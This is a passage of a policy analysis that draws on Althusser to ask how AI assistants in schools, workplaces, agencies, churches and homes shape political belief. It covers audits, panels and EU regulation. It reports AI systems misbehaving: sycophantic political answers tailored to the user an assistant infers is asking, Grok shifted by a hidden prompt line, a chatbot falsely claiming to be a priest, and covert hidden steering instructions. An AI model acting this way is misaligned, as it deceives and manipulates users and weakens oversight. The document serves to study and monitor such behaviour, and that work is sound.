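AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults about five weeks before the midterms and found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a March survey by Verasight, 63% said they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to choose a candidate (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026).

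Voters who do use assistants may rely on them most for minor offices. An American ballot can list dozens of judges, school board members and local measures that few voters know anything about. The New Republic repeats accounts of a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and of a man in Baltimore who spent about 20 hours researching his last ballot but only one hour on this one. The persuasion experiments suggest that weakly held opinions are easier to change, so an assistant could have more effect on a race for county judge than on the race for president. The effect would also be harder to detect, because hardly anyone polls county judge races.

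Tests of how well assistants answer questions about elections seem to produce very different results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) tested seven products for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* and found faults in only 14% of answers on how to vote.

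| Test | Subject | Answers at fault | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections in general | 90% | Any failure of accuracy, balance or sourcing |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections in general | 36% | At least one factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 29% | Wrong, outdated or incomplete |
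| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% | Wrong or outdated |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 14% | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact |

The tests disagree largely because they define faults differently. The two that counted wrong or outdated answers about voting found similar rates, 12% and 14%, even though they used different questions and products. Both also found large differences between assistants. In October, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

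A wrong deadline can stop someone from voting without changing their opinion. The risk is greater for people who ask in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, and 55% of the Spanish ones. In the October test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit of political slant would miss these failures, though they could affect who governs.

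AI companies and outside organizations both shape the election information that assistants give. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now includes registration and polling place information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had been sending voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

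Campaigns can influence what voters ask an assistant, though they can't write its instructions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner asked the assistants about the main lines of attack on Democratic candidates in ten close races. On these questions, reference works such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. The change came from the question and hardly at all from the choice of assistant. A campaign that gets voters to ask about a scandal therefore also changes which sources the assistant uses. None of the six assistants that de la Fuente and colleagues tested endorsed false claims about the voting system itself more than 4% of the time.

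An assistant also sets topics when the question is open. Miyazaki and Thompson found that Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT hardly searched for polls, and a quarter of its citations were to government websites. Claude's answers may therefore lead a voter to think about who is ahead, while GPT's may lead them to think about how to register.

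There is little evidence about how AI assistants affect voters, and most of it is reassuring. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had 2,858 people look up political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be persuasive. The sessions were short, and the researchers chose the subjects. The tests measured whether people believed true and false claims, so a chatbot could change someone's view of what to do about immigration without affecting the results.

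In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), 2,474 voters in California and Texas took part in an experiment with a voter-information chatbot. Those who used it rated it unbiased, said they were more likely to vote and felt warmer towards supporters of the other party. Most people would call this a success. It also fits Althusser's view that the political apparatus worked by attaching people to parliamentary democracy itself, whichever party they chose. Ordinary civic education would explain the result equally well, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

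The French media researcher Badouard wonders how many people will wake up on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round of France's presidential election, and ask a chatbot to recommend a candidate based on their conversations over the past months. An assistant that answered from its memory of those conversations might mostly repeat the voters' own opinions and add a candidate's name. Choosing the candidate would still take judgement, since few voters agree with one candidate about everything.

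### Public services

Althusser put government offices in the repressive apparatus. A benefits office has power over people because it can stop their money, but its chatbot mostly explains rules, which is closer to what he thought schools did. Claimants can't switch to another office, so whether they can avoid the chatbot depends on the agency keeping a telephone line and a desk open.

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. The following March, The Markup, a news site, found that it was advising them to break the law. The chatbot wrongly said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

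Both mistakes favoured owners, as a follower of Althusser might have predicted. But the city's assistant was contradicting the city's own laws, which would not normally help a state secure its authority. The voucher mistake, at least, has a more ordinary explanation. Refusing vouchers is legal in much of the United States, so a model's American training text will have included plenty of advice to landlords that is correct elsewhere.

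The British government was more careful with GOV.UK Chat, which it offered to up to 15,000 business users in a trial from late 2024. It gave the assistant rules meant to stop it from taking political positions. Such rules keep out opinions, but an answer can still make a policy look settled without defending it. If a claimant asks why her benefit has stopped, an accurate answer explains that she missed an appointment and how long the penalty lasts. It needn't mention that people dispute whether such penalties do any good, so she may come away thinking they are not open to question.

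A printed leaflet could have the same effect, so it would be useful to compare the chatbot with whatever it replaced, but nobody seems to have done so. Tests of government chatbots have measured errors and satisfaction, and there is no good evidence on whether the chatbots change what people think of a policy.

### Workplaces

The workplace isn't on Althusser's list, because he treated it as part of production. An assistant that an employer provides therefore falls outside his categories, even though some adults may find it the hardest to avoid.

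Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) had already put daily use at work at 23% in November 2025, up from 15% that April. The two surveys' figures for any use at work are similar, since 45% of NORC's respondents said they never used AI there. Their figures for daily use differ, probably because the respondents and the wording of the questions were different. Neither survey shows how many people use their employer's assistant and how many secretly use their own account, which matters for working out who configured the assistant.

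An employer can choose the AI assistant's supplier, write its system prompt, connect it to company documents and often read the logs. These choices can affect what workers learn about their rights, even if no one intends harm. For example, most private-sector employees in the United States have had the right to tell colleagues what they earn since 1935. If a worker asks about this and the assistant answers from a staff handbook that calls salaries confidential, it may tell her she can't.

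Employers have also considered more deliberate controls on speech in other workplace software. In 2020, The Intercept reported that Facebook had demonstrated a feature of its office messaging product that would let employers suppress topics, using "unionize" as an example. Facebook dropped the plan after complaints. In 2022, The Intercept published a list of words that Amazon was considering blocking in a planned staff app, including "union" and "pay raise". Amazon said the app might never launch. Neither product was an AI assistant, but one line in an assistant's system prompt can suppress a topic too. Workers are less likely to notice this than a blocked message, because the assistant still replies pleasantly about something else.

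There appears to be no published test of what employers' AI assistants say about unions, strikes or pay. There is also little evidence on whether these assistants influence employees' beliefs. The autocomplete experiments are the most relevant, because people often use AI to draft text at work, but their participants wrote about public issues. An employee who drafts a memo in favour of her own department's reorganisation has reasons to start supporting it besides the AI's suggestions.

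### Churches

Religious chatbots are easy to find, but it is hard to tell how many people use them. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that one app, Bible Chat, had passed 30 million downloads, though some people may have used it only once. Users choose these apps freely and can delete them, so in that respect they are much freer than medieval parishioners were.

Churches often have no say in the answers religious chatbots give. In 2023 the news site Rest of World tested several chatbots that Indian programmers had built to answer in the voice of Krishna, drawing on the Bhagavad Gita. Some condoned killing in the name of duty, and some praised Narendra Modi, the prime minister, and criticised his rival Rahul Gandhi. Because the Gita is about two thousand years old, the opinions about these politicians presumably came from the underlying model, and a reader who took them for religious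 teaching would have been mistaken about their source.

Religious bodies that run their own chatbots can correct them. Catholic Answers, an American organisation that defends Catholic doctrine, introduced a chatbot called "Father Justin" in April 2024. It claimed to be a real priest and approved of baptising a baby in a sports drink. Within days the organisation removed the character's priestly title and clerical collar.

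The one good set of experiments suggests that machines are weak preachers. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied visitors to a temple in Kyoto where a robot gives sermons. People found the robot less credible than human monks, and those who had heard it donated less. Online, Christians who believed that a program had written a sermon also found it less credible. Faith may depend on believing that the preacher has staked something on it, which a machine can't do. But the robot played recorded sermons and couldn't respond to listeners, so the study is limited evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for months.

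### Homes

At home, children have usually started using AI before their parents. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and about three in ten used them every day. Only 8% of parents of children aged 12 or under said their child used them, though some of the others may not know. A Common Sense Media survey the same year found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or character. About a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends.

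Parents choose some of these products and can adjust a few settings. In ChatGPT they can link a teenager's account to their own, set hours when it won't work and turn off its memory, but they can't read the conversations. They may not know that a toy has any settings to adjust. In December 2025, NBC News tested several AI toys, including Miiloo, a talking toy from the Chinese company Miriat. When asked whether Taiwan was a country, it lowered its voice and said that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Such a toy can bring a rule of the Chinese state, or at least a position that Chinese developers have to respect, into an American home, which the parents presumably didn't intend when they bought it.

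A four-year-old may not take any notice. Studies of children and AI companions have focused, for good reasons, on loneliness, self-harm and sexual content, and hardly anyone has studied what the children come to believe about politics, work or authority. Althusser, who paired the family with the school, would consider this the largest gap.

### The comparison with the medieval Church

In Althusser's history, separate institutions took over most of the medieval Church's functions. AI assistants appear to be recombining them. A sixteen-year-old may use the same company's model for a history essay in the morning, for the rota at her supermarket job in the afternoon and for advice about her father at night. Althusser's list has no category for a single product used in all three settings.

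The separation between institutions protects people to some extent. What Chinese and German children heard at home seems to have affected how much of the school's message they absorbed. If the same model helps the teacher plan the lesson, the pupil write it up and the father explain it over dinner, the pupil will hear less that contradicts any slant in the model. This worry is reasonable, but nobody has yet produced evidence for it. Suppliers normally keep school and business accounts apart from personal ones, so what someone types into a personal account at night shouldn't reach their employer. Someone who uses one personal account for everything doesn't have that protection.

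The comparison with the Church describes AI companies poorly, though. The Church also chose the subjects. Its calendar set what people heard about and when, and from 1215 it required them to confess at least once a year, whereas an assistant mostly answers questions that users choose. Western Europe also had one Church, while competing assistants draw on different sources. Most pairs of models in Miyazaki and Thompson's test shared less than 10% of their sources. That figure probably exaggerates the variety, because many outlets print the same agency reports, and Yahoo, the outlet Claude used most, republishes many articles from elsewhere. Even so, the variety is greater than the Church would have accepted.

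A medieval clerk is a better comparison for an AI assistant in an office. Kings, noble families and towns employed clergy to write their letters and keep their accounts, since few other people could write Latin. The clerk took orders from his employer, but the Church's schools had taught him to read and shaped much of what he thought proper. An office assistant likewise follows the employer's instructions, but it shares its training with the assistants used in classrooms and homes.

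An investigator could separate the two influences by asking the same model in all three places whether an employee may refuse overtime. If the answers agree despite the different system prompts, their content probably comes from the company that trained the model. If only the office version leaves out the employee's rights, the employer's instructions or documents are the first place to look.

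## Which channels to monitor and what to measure

An oversight body can't watch every classroom, office and app, so it has to decide where to look first. The evidence on schools, persuasion and AI companies suggests six criteria:

- reach: how many people the channel affects
- compulsion: what people lose by refusing to use the assistant
- topic-setting: whether the institution decides what people discuss, which made a large difference in the field experiment on basic income
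- leverage: how easily one government or owner can change what people read
- concealment: how hard it is for outsiders to see the influence
- isolation: how few other sources, such as family, people have on the same subject

Each channel in the table gets 0 (little), 1 (some) or 2 (a lot) on each criterion, and its total is the sum of these scores. The scores are judgements, and a monitor should redo them for its own country. Input channels get 0 for compulsion because the company that shapes an assistant's answers can't make anyone read them. Governments have no row because they act through the other channels, so their power counts under leverage.

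| Channel | Type | Reach | Compulsion | Topic-setting | Leverage | Concealment | Isolation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Delivery | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Employers | Delivery | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| System prompts | Input | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Public agencies | Delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Post-training | Input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
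| Training text | Input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| News and search summaries | Delivery | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Apps, companions and toys at home | Delivery | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Web retrieval | Input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Election campaigns | Delivery | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Churches | Delivery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Schools and employers tie. Employers' assistants are harder to inspect, but schools come first because they assign essays on history, government and property, while most employers assign memos and spreadsheets. Schools get only 1 for reach because most countries have no national programme. They would get 2 in El Salvador if its expansion goes ahead, and much lower scores in a district that bans assistants.

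System prompts and public agencies have the same total, but system prompts rank higher because one edit can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get the next day. An agency that closed its telephone line and its desk would score 2 for compulsion and tie with schools. Post-training could reasonably swap places with system prompts. It is harder to inspect but takes longer to change, which gives a monitor more time to notice a change.

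Apps at home rank low despite their huge audience, because people choose them and rarely discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for advice on whom to vote for in about 0.01%. Toys would rank higher if ranked separately, since a four-year-old has few other sources. Election campaigns deserve more attention in the weeks before a vote than their total suggests.

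Compulsion affects the top of the table more than any other criterion. Without it, system prompts would come first with 8 points, and schools, employers, public agencies and post-training would tie on 7.

### Prompts, contracts and training text

A monitor should ask any school, employer or agency that runs an assistant for the assistant's system prompt and the contract with the supplier. The contract should show whose model the assistant uses, who may change its instructions, who can read the conversations, and whether the supplier has to report updates.

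Companies disclose much less about their consumer products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced products, while xAI regularly published Grok's. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that many models have instructions not to reveal their prompts to users.

A published prompt may also be incomplete. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a line telling the chatbot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published, and suggested that the company publish each new version automatically instead of by hand. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared official and leaked histories of Claude's prompts and found that the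 leaked prompts changed more than ten times as much from one version to the next as the official ones. The leaked histories may mix prompts from different products, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic hid anything. To settle such questions, a monitor would need every version as it goes live, with the time of the change.

Developers could report how much of their training text in each language comes from state-controlled outlets. Matching web addresses, as Li and colleagues do, is simpler but misses broadcasters with little web presence. Matching the wording, as Waight and colleagues do, finds more of this text but requires a collection of known state articles to compare with.

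These counts can help a monitor choose which languages to test first. In the web text that Li and colleagues searched, state media supply 5.3% of pages in Kazakh and the same share in Arabic. Controlled outlets produce 68% of the state media pages in Kazakh and 83% in Arabic. Kazakhstan and Jordan both have national education programmes with OpenAI, so a monitor could start with the answers that their teachers and pupils get in these languages. Hausa has a higher share of state media pages, 7.0%, but almost all of them come from independent broadcasters.

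The choice of comparison language matters too. When Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese state media, its answers also changed in other languages, most of all in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. An auditor who compared two languages with similar writing systems could miss a slant that they share.

### Paired audits

In a paired audit, the auditor asks the same question under two conditions that differ in only one respect, such as the language, the product or the person who seems to be asking.

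Comparing versions of an AI assistant can reveal what its owner has added. The Decoder reports that the New York Times put the same political questions to several versions of Grok. On 8 July 2025, Grok's answer to how many genders there are was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, under new instructions not to trust mainstream media blindly, its answer was two. A business version without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, so an auditor who tested only that version would have missed most of the shift.

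The user's apparent politics can matter even more than the product. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six models, sometimes adding a sentence saying the user was a conservative Republican. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the most partisan questions without that sentence, and the share fell by 28–62 percentage points when it was added. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. When the user gave no identity, most models guessed that a researcher, pollster or academic was asking, and that this person usually wanted the Democratic answer. An ordinary questionnaire may therefore partly measure how a model answers people who seem to be auditors.

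Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, made the test look like ordinary use. Scripted users revealed randomly assigned political views in small talk, asked about a subject such as abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Across 7,500 conversations with six systems, Timoneda recorded which users got an answer. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, but with other users 5% of the time or less. An auditor who counted refusals as neutral would rate both models as centrist.

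Timoneda recommends that developers report, for each topic, how many users get an answer, how much getting one depends on their politics, how much the position in the answer depends on their politics, and what a refusal conveys. A school inspector could use the same method with invented pupils.

Audit results also depend on how requests are worded. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. With neutrally framed requests, GPT's answers were mostly neutral on 77 issues, while Claude's were mostly in favour on 21 and neutral on 31. No model was mostly against any proposal with these requests, which may reflect how the researchers chose and worded the proposals. When the researchers asked for a text for or against a proposal, the models usually argued the requested side.

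Audits are still useful despite the effects of rewording. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* found that larger models rarely changed their votes when researchers rephrased the prompt, and that the broad political pattern stayed the same for all models. A practical audit would use many questions in several wordings and report the spread as well as the average. The political compass test has too few economic questions for this purpose, since Althusser's claims most need testing on property and work, and the test's economic scale relies on only 18 questions, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

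A thorough audit gets large quickly. Testing 50 questions in two languages on three products, with three user identities, three wordings and ten repetitions, requires 27,000 answers. Software can collect this many. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day for about four months. They used 573 basic questions and 22 variations on each.

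An audit of this size will also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 500 questions for change at the 5% level, about 25 will seem to have changed by chance. The auditor should therefore retest any apparent change on fresh answers before reporting it.

### A log of political changes

A single audit describes an assistant only at the time of the test. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to judge 40 actions by recent American presidents and 15 possible reforms. The judgements were mostly stable, but three services changed in ways an ordinary user would hardly have noticed.

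The first visible sign of a change in Mistral's chatbot was a renamed option. From that day on, its scores were milder and its stated confidence was about one point lower on a five-point scale. For six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cutoff than usual and rated the reforms as less contested. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 judged that 8–14% of the presidential actions had no material effect, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. Anthropic's published system prompt did not change that month, so a monitor relying on published prompts would have missed this episode.

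A model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measured bias halved over seven weeks under the same recorded version name, while a related measure hardly changed. Normal variation also differs between models. In the same paper, Claude models gave the same answers to identical prompts 97.5–98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, whereas a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. A monitor should therefore set a separate alarm level for each model.

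In Vasilyev's data, answers differed more between consecutive days, when the order of the questions changed, than between two runs on the same day. For most of the chatbots, this extra difference was about as large as the further change over the next 24 days. The effect of question order can't be fully separated from the effect of a day passing in this study, but a monitor should keep the order fixed or randomise it in every run. Cen and colleagues also suggest including questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the news. If those answers change, the company has probably changed something.

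The log should contain complete answers as well as scores. Grok 3 was no longer available, so Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because he had saved the old conversations. Grok 3 had adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. But the average score, on a scale from 0 to 10 with refusals counted as 5, moved only from 5.10 to 4.72.

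Newer versions aren't reliably more even-handed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how consistently models treated opposing political requests, in both tone and helpfulness. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. A school that approved GPT-5 would need to retest its assistant after each update.

### Panels and access to data

Audits can show what an assistant tells people but not whether they believe it. Measuring belief requires a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions several times over months or years. The study should record participants' opinions and conduct, who set the topic of their conversations with assistants, and what other sources they used.

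People's memories of their conversations are a poor substitute for the transcripts. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, gave them to researchers and answered a survey. They supplied 138,231 conversations, about 461 each. The researchers recruited them on a website for paid research, and anyone unwilling to share their conversations couldn't take part. People with embarrassing or politically risky conversations are probably the least likely to agree, so this method may miss some of the people a monitor most wants to study.

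The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on large online services, may offer another route to data. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, with obligations beginning in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will be able to request internal data, while others can request data that is publicly accessible in the product. The designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and it remains unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. The publicly accessible data may also reveal little, since most conversations are private.

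Researchers have had trouble getting data from other platforms under the same law. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that companies have delayed or refused requests for public data. To request internal data, researchers may have to specify exactly what they need before they know what exists. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that funders often want proof of access before they award a grant, but researchers need a grant to complete the application for access. A monitor could help by publishing a standard request for ChatGPT data, such as weekly counts of political topics by language.

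### How many people a panel needs

Suppose a monitor compares pupils who use an assistant with similar pupils who don't. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, and it uses a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people it needs is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, as in the open conversation about basic income, takes about 121 people per group. The covert argument's effect is roughly a tenth as large, at 0.034 SD, so detecting it takes about 13,600 people per group, more than a hundred times as many.

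Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the required sample sizes. Most of the variation in people's June opinions already existed in January, so a monitor who knows their January opinions can subtract the predictable part. This multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between earlier and later opinions.

| Correlation with earlier opinions | People per group to detect 0.36 SD | People per group to detect 0.034 SD |
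|---|---|---|
| No earlier measure | 121 | 13,600 |
| 0.7 | 62 | 6,900 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,600 |

Velez and colleagues measured opinions on basic income up to six times before their experiment began. They compared 1,154 people who had the covert argument with 1,412 who didn't, and reported a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.018 SD. Without the earlier measurements, it would have been about 0.040 SD. The smaller standard error cuts the required sample from 13,600 to about 2,800 people per group. Even so, the study had an 80% or better chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.05 SD, so it could easily have missed the smaller effect it found.

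A survey in schools would need a larger sample, because pupils in the same school influence one another and are similar to begin with. If a monitor surveyed 25 pupils per school and 5% of the remaining variation lay between schools, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, to about 6,200 pupils in roughly 250 schools for each group. El Salvador has enough schools for this. In Estonia, two such groups would include about 60% of the 20,000 students the programme has reached.

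Slow influence is easier to detect if it accumulates. If an assistant moved opinion by 0.034 SD every eight weeks for 40 weeks, the total would be 0.17 SD, and about 540 people per group would be enough to detect it, even without measuring their earlier opinions. But the weekly surveys in the basic income experiment found no sign of this accumulation. Over several years, people's earlier opinions also predict their later ones less well. If the correlation between them fell to 0.6, detecting a lasting effect of 0.034 SD would again require about 8,700 people per group.

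Monitoring has to begin before a school introduces an assistant, because nobody can measure pupils' earlier opinions afterwards. It also needs comparable groups. If pupils with an assistant already differ from the others by 0.05 SD because their schools are richer, a larger sample will make the estimate look more certain without removing that bias.

Audits can detect a hidden instruction much sooner than panels can detect its effect. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues tested their hidden instructions on 100 opening messages. The assistant raised basic income in 30% of conversations when instructed to support the policy and in 23% when instructed to oppose it. An unmodified assistant would presumably raise it far less often, so an auditor could detect such steering with 100 messages, whereas measuring its effect on opinion would take thousands of people. An auditor who didn't know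 which subject to look for would need many more messages.

Auditors can also look for ideological steering without knowing its exact wording. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a detection method on the published Grok 4 system prompt and on a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method seemed to work, but the researchers tried only one altered version of this prompt, and a company might make a subtler change.

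### What Althusser adds to the measures

A media regulator would probably choose most of these measures without knowing Althusser's theory. Regulators already ask who owns a broadcaster and whether its coverage is balanced, and they survey audiences. Disclosure of prompts, checks on training text, paired audits and change logs address the same concerns in a new product. Researchers have also studied topic-setting in newspapers.

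Compulsion is less familiar to a broadcasting regulator, because people can usually turn off a television. Althusser's theory gives the monitor a reason to ask schools and employers which people must use an assistant, for which tasks, and what happens to those who refuse. It also suggests checking whether a school's assistant gives different advice about an unfair order at work to pupils on vocational courses than to pupils preparing for university.

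The theory also gives monitors a reason to look for assumptions that all the answers share, which paired audits can't detect. A monitor could ask an assistant what kinds of owners a factory might have, then check the answer against a list, drawn up beforehand, that includes shareholders, families, workers, cooperatives and the state. Comparing the answer with the school's textbook would show whether the assistant narrows the range or repeats what pupils were already learning. The theory doesn't specify how many of these possibilities a fair answer should mention, so economists and historians with different politics would have to agree on the list.

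## Who should monitor, and the risk that the monitor steers opinion

Somebody would have to choose those economists and historians, and a government that chose them would gain some influence over what counts as a fair answer about who may own a factory. Whoever words the audit questions or decides which changes to report would gain similar influence. Existing law gives little guidance because legislators wrote it mostly with fraud, violence and social media in mind.

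### What existing rules cover

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Channels it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | Any company, school, employer or agency | Influence that causes no significant harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 | Election persuasion tools; grading, hiring and benefit decisions | Ordinary answers to pupils, staff and claimants |
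| EU AI Act, summary of training content | In force | Training text | State articles copied onto other sites |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Post-training of the most advanced models, some system prompts | Unplanned slants; a school's own instructions |
| EU Digital Services Act | Duties for ChatGPT start in January 2027 | ChatGPT's search, perhaps its chat | Smaller assistants; most school and office versions |
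| US state laws | In force in some states | Bots that pose as humans; some public agencies | Nearly all influence on opinion |

None of these rules requires a ministry or school to publish its contract with an AI supplier or the instructions it gives the assistant. Outsiders may be able to obtain them through individual freedom of information requests.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

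1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or do so in practice, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes as non-binding, interpret parts of the ban broadly. The ban applies to a school that uses an assistant as well as the company that made it. It can also apply when nobody intended any manipulation, for example if a system learned to manipulate people from its training data.

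The fourth condition excludes most political influence. The European Commission mainly has physical, psychological, financial and economic harms in mind. If a company gave its assistant the hidden instruction about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested, a court might well call the instruction manipulative. But such a small effect is hard to call a material distortion, and thinking less of basic income doesn't cause anyone injury or financial loss. EPD's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) similarly argues that significant harm is very difficult to prove in elections. A slanted history lesson would probably be excluded for the same reason.

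The Act's high-risk rules cover systems intended to influence how people vote, and systems that grade pupils or decide admissions. They would cover a campaign's persuasion bot but not an assistant that explains the French Revolution. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and these rules now start in December 2027, eight months after France's presidential election.

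Developers must also publish a summary of what they trained on, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains. In the Commission's template, they list the web domains that supplied the most text. The list could reveal a heavy reliance on state broadcasters, but it would miss the many copies of state articles on other sites.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through the targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. Unlike the ban, this definition covers beliefs and doesn't require proof that a particular person suffered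 harm. But the word "strategic" seems to exclude unplanned slants, such as those a model picks up from state media in its training text.

Signatories to the code must normally let independent evaluators test their models and must give the evaluators relevant information, which can include the system prompt. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. However, a company can skip outside evaluation if a new model seems at least as safe as an earlier one, judged partly by quick benchmark tests that might miss a new political slant. Signing is also voluntary. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

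The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to elections, among other things, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law also covers risks to civic discourse. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They think the assessment should also cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, because the law lists media pluralism as a separate concern. If the Commission agrees, the law could apply to the system prompt and post-training of the world's most popular assistant.

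Monitoring under the EU's Digital Services Act would miss many assistants, because the Act's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A smaller assistant can be covered if it is part of a larger platform, as Grok is on X. An AI tutor that a ministry builds on OpenAI's model would probably not be covered.

Enforcement is also divided. The Commission's AI Office supervises products whose supplier also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, according to EUbusiness. The AI Office would therefore supervise Estonia's ChatGPT Edu, while national authorities would supervise a homework helper that a small firm built on someone else's model, in the country where pupils use it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict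 their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities may be less prepared. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point for enforcement.

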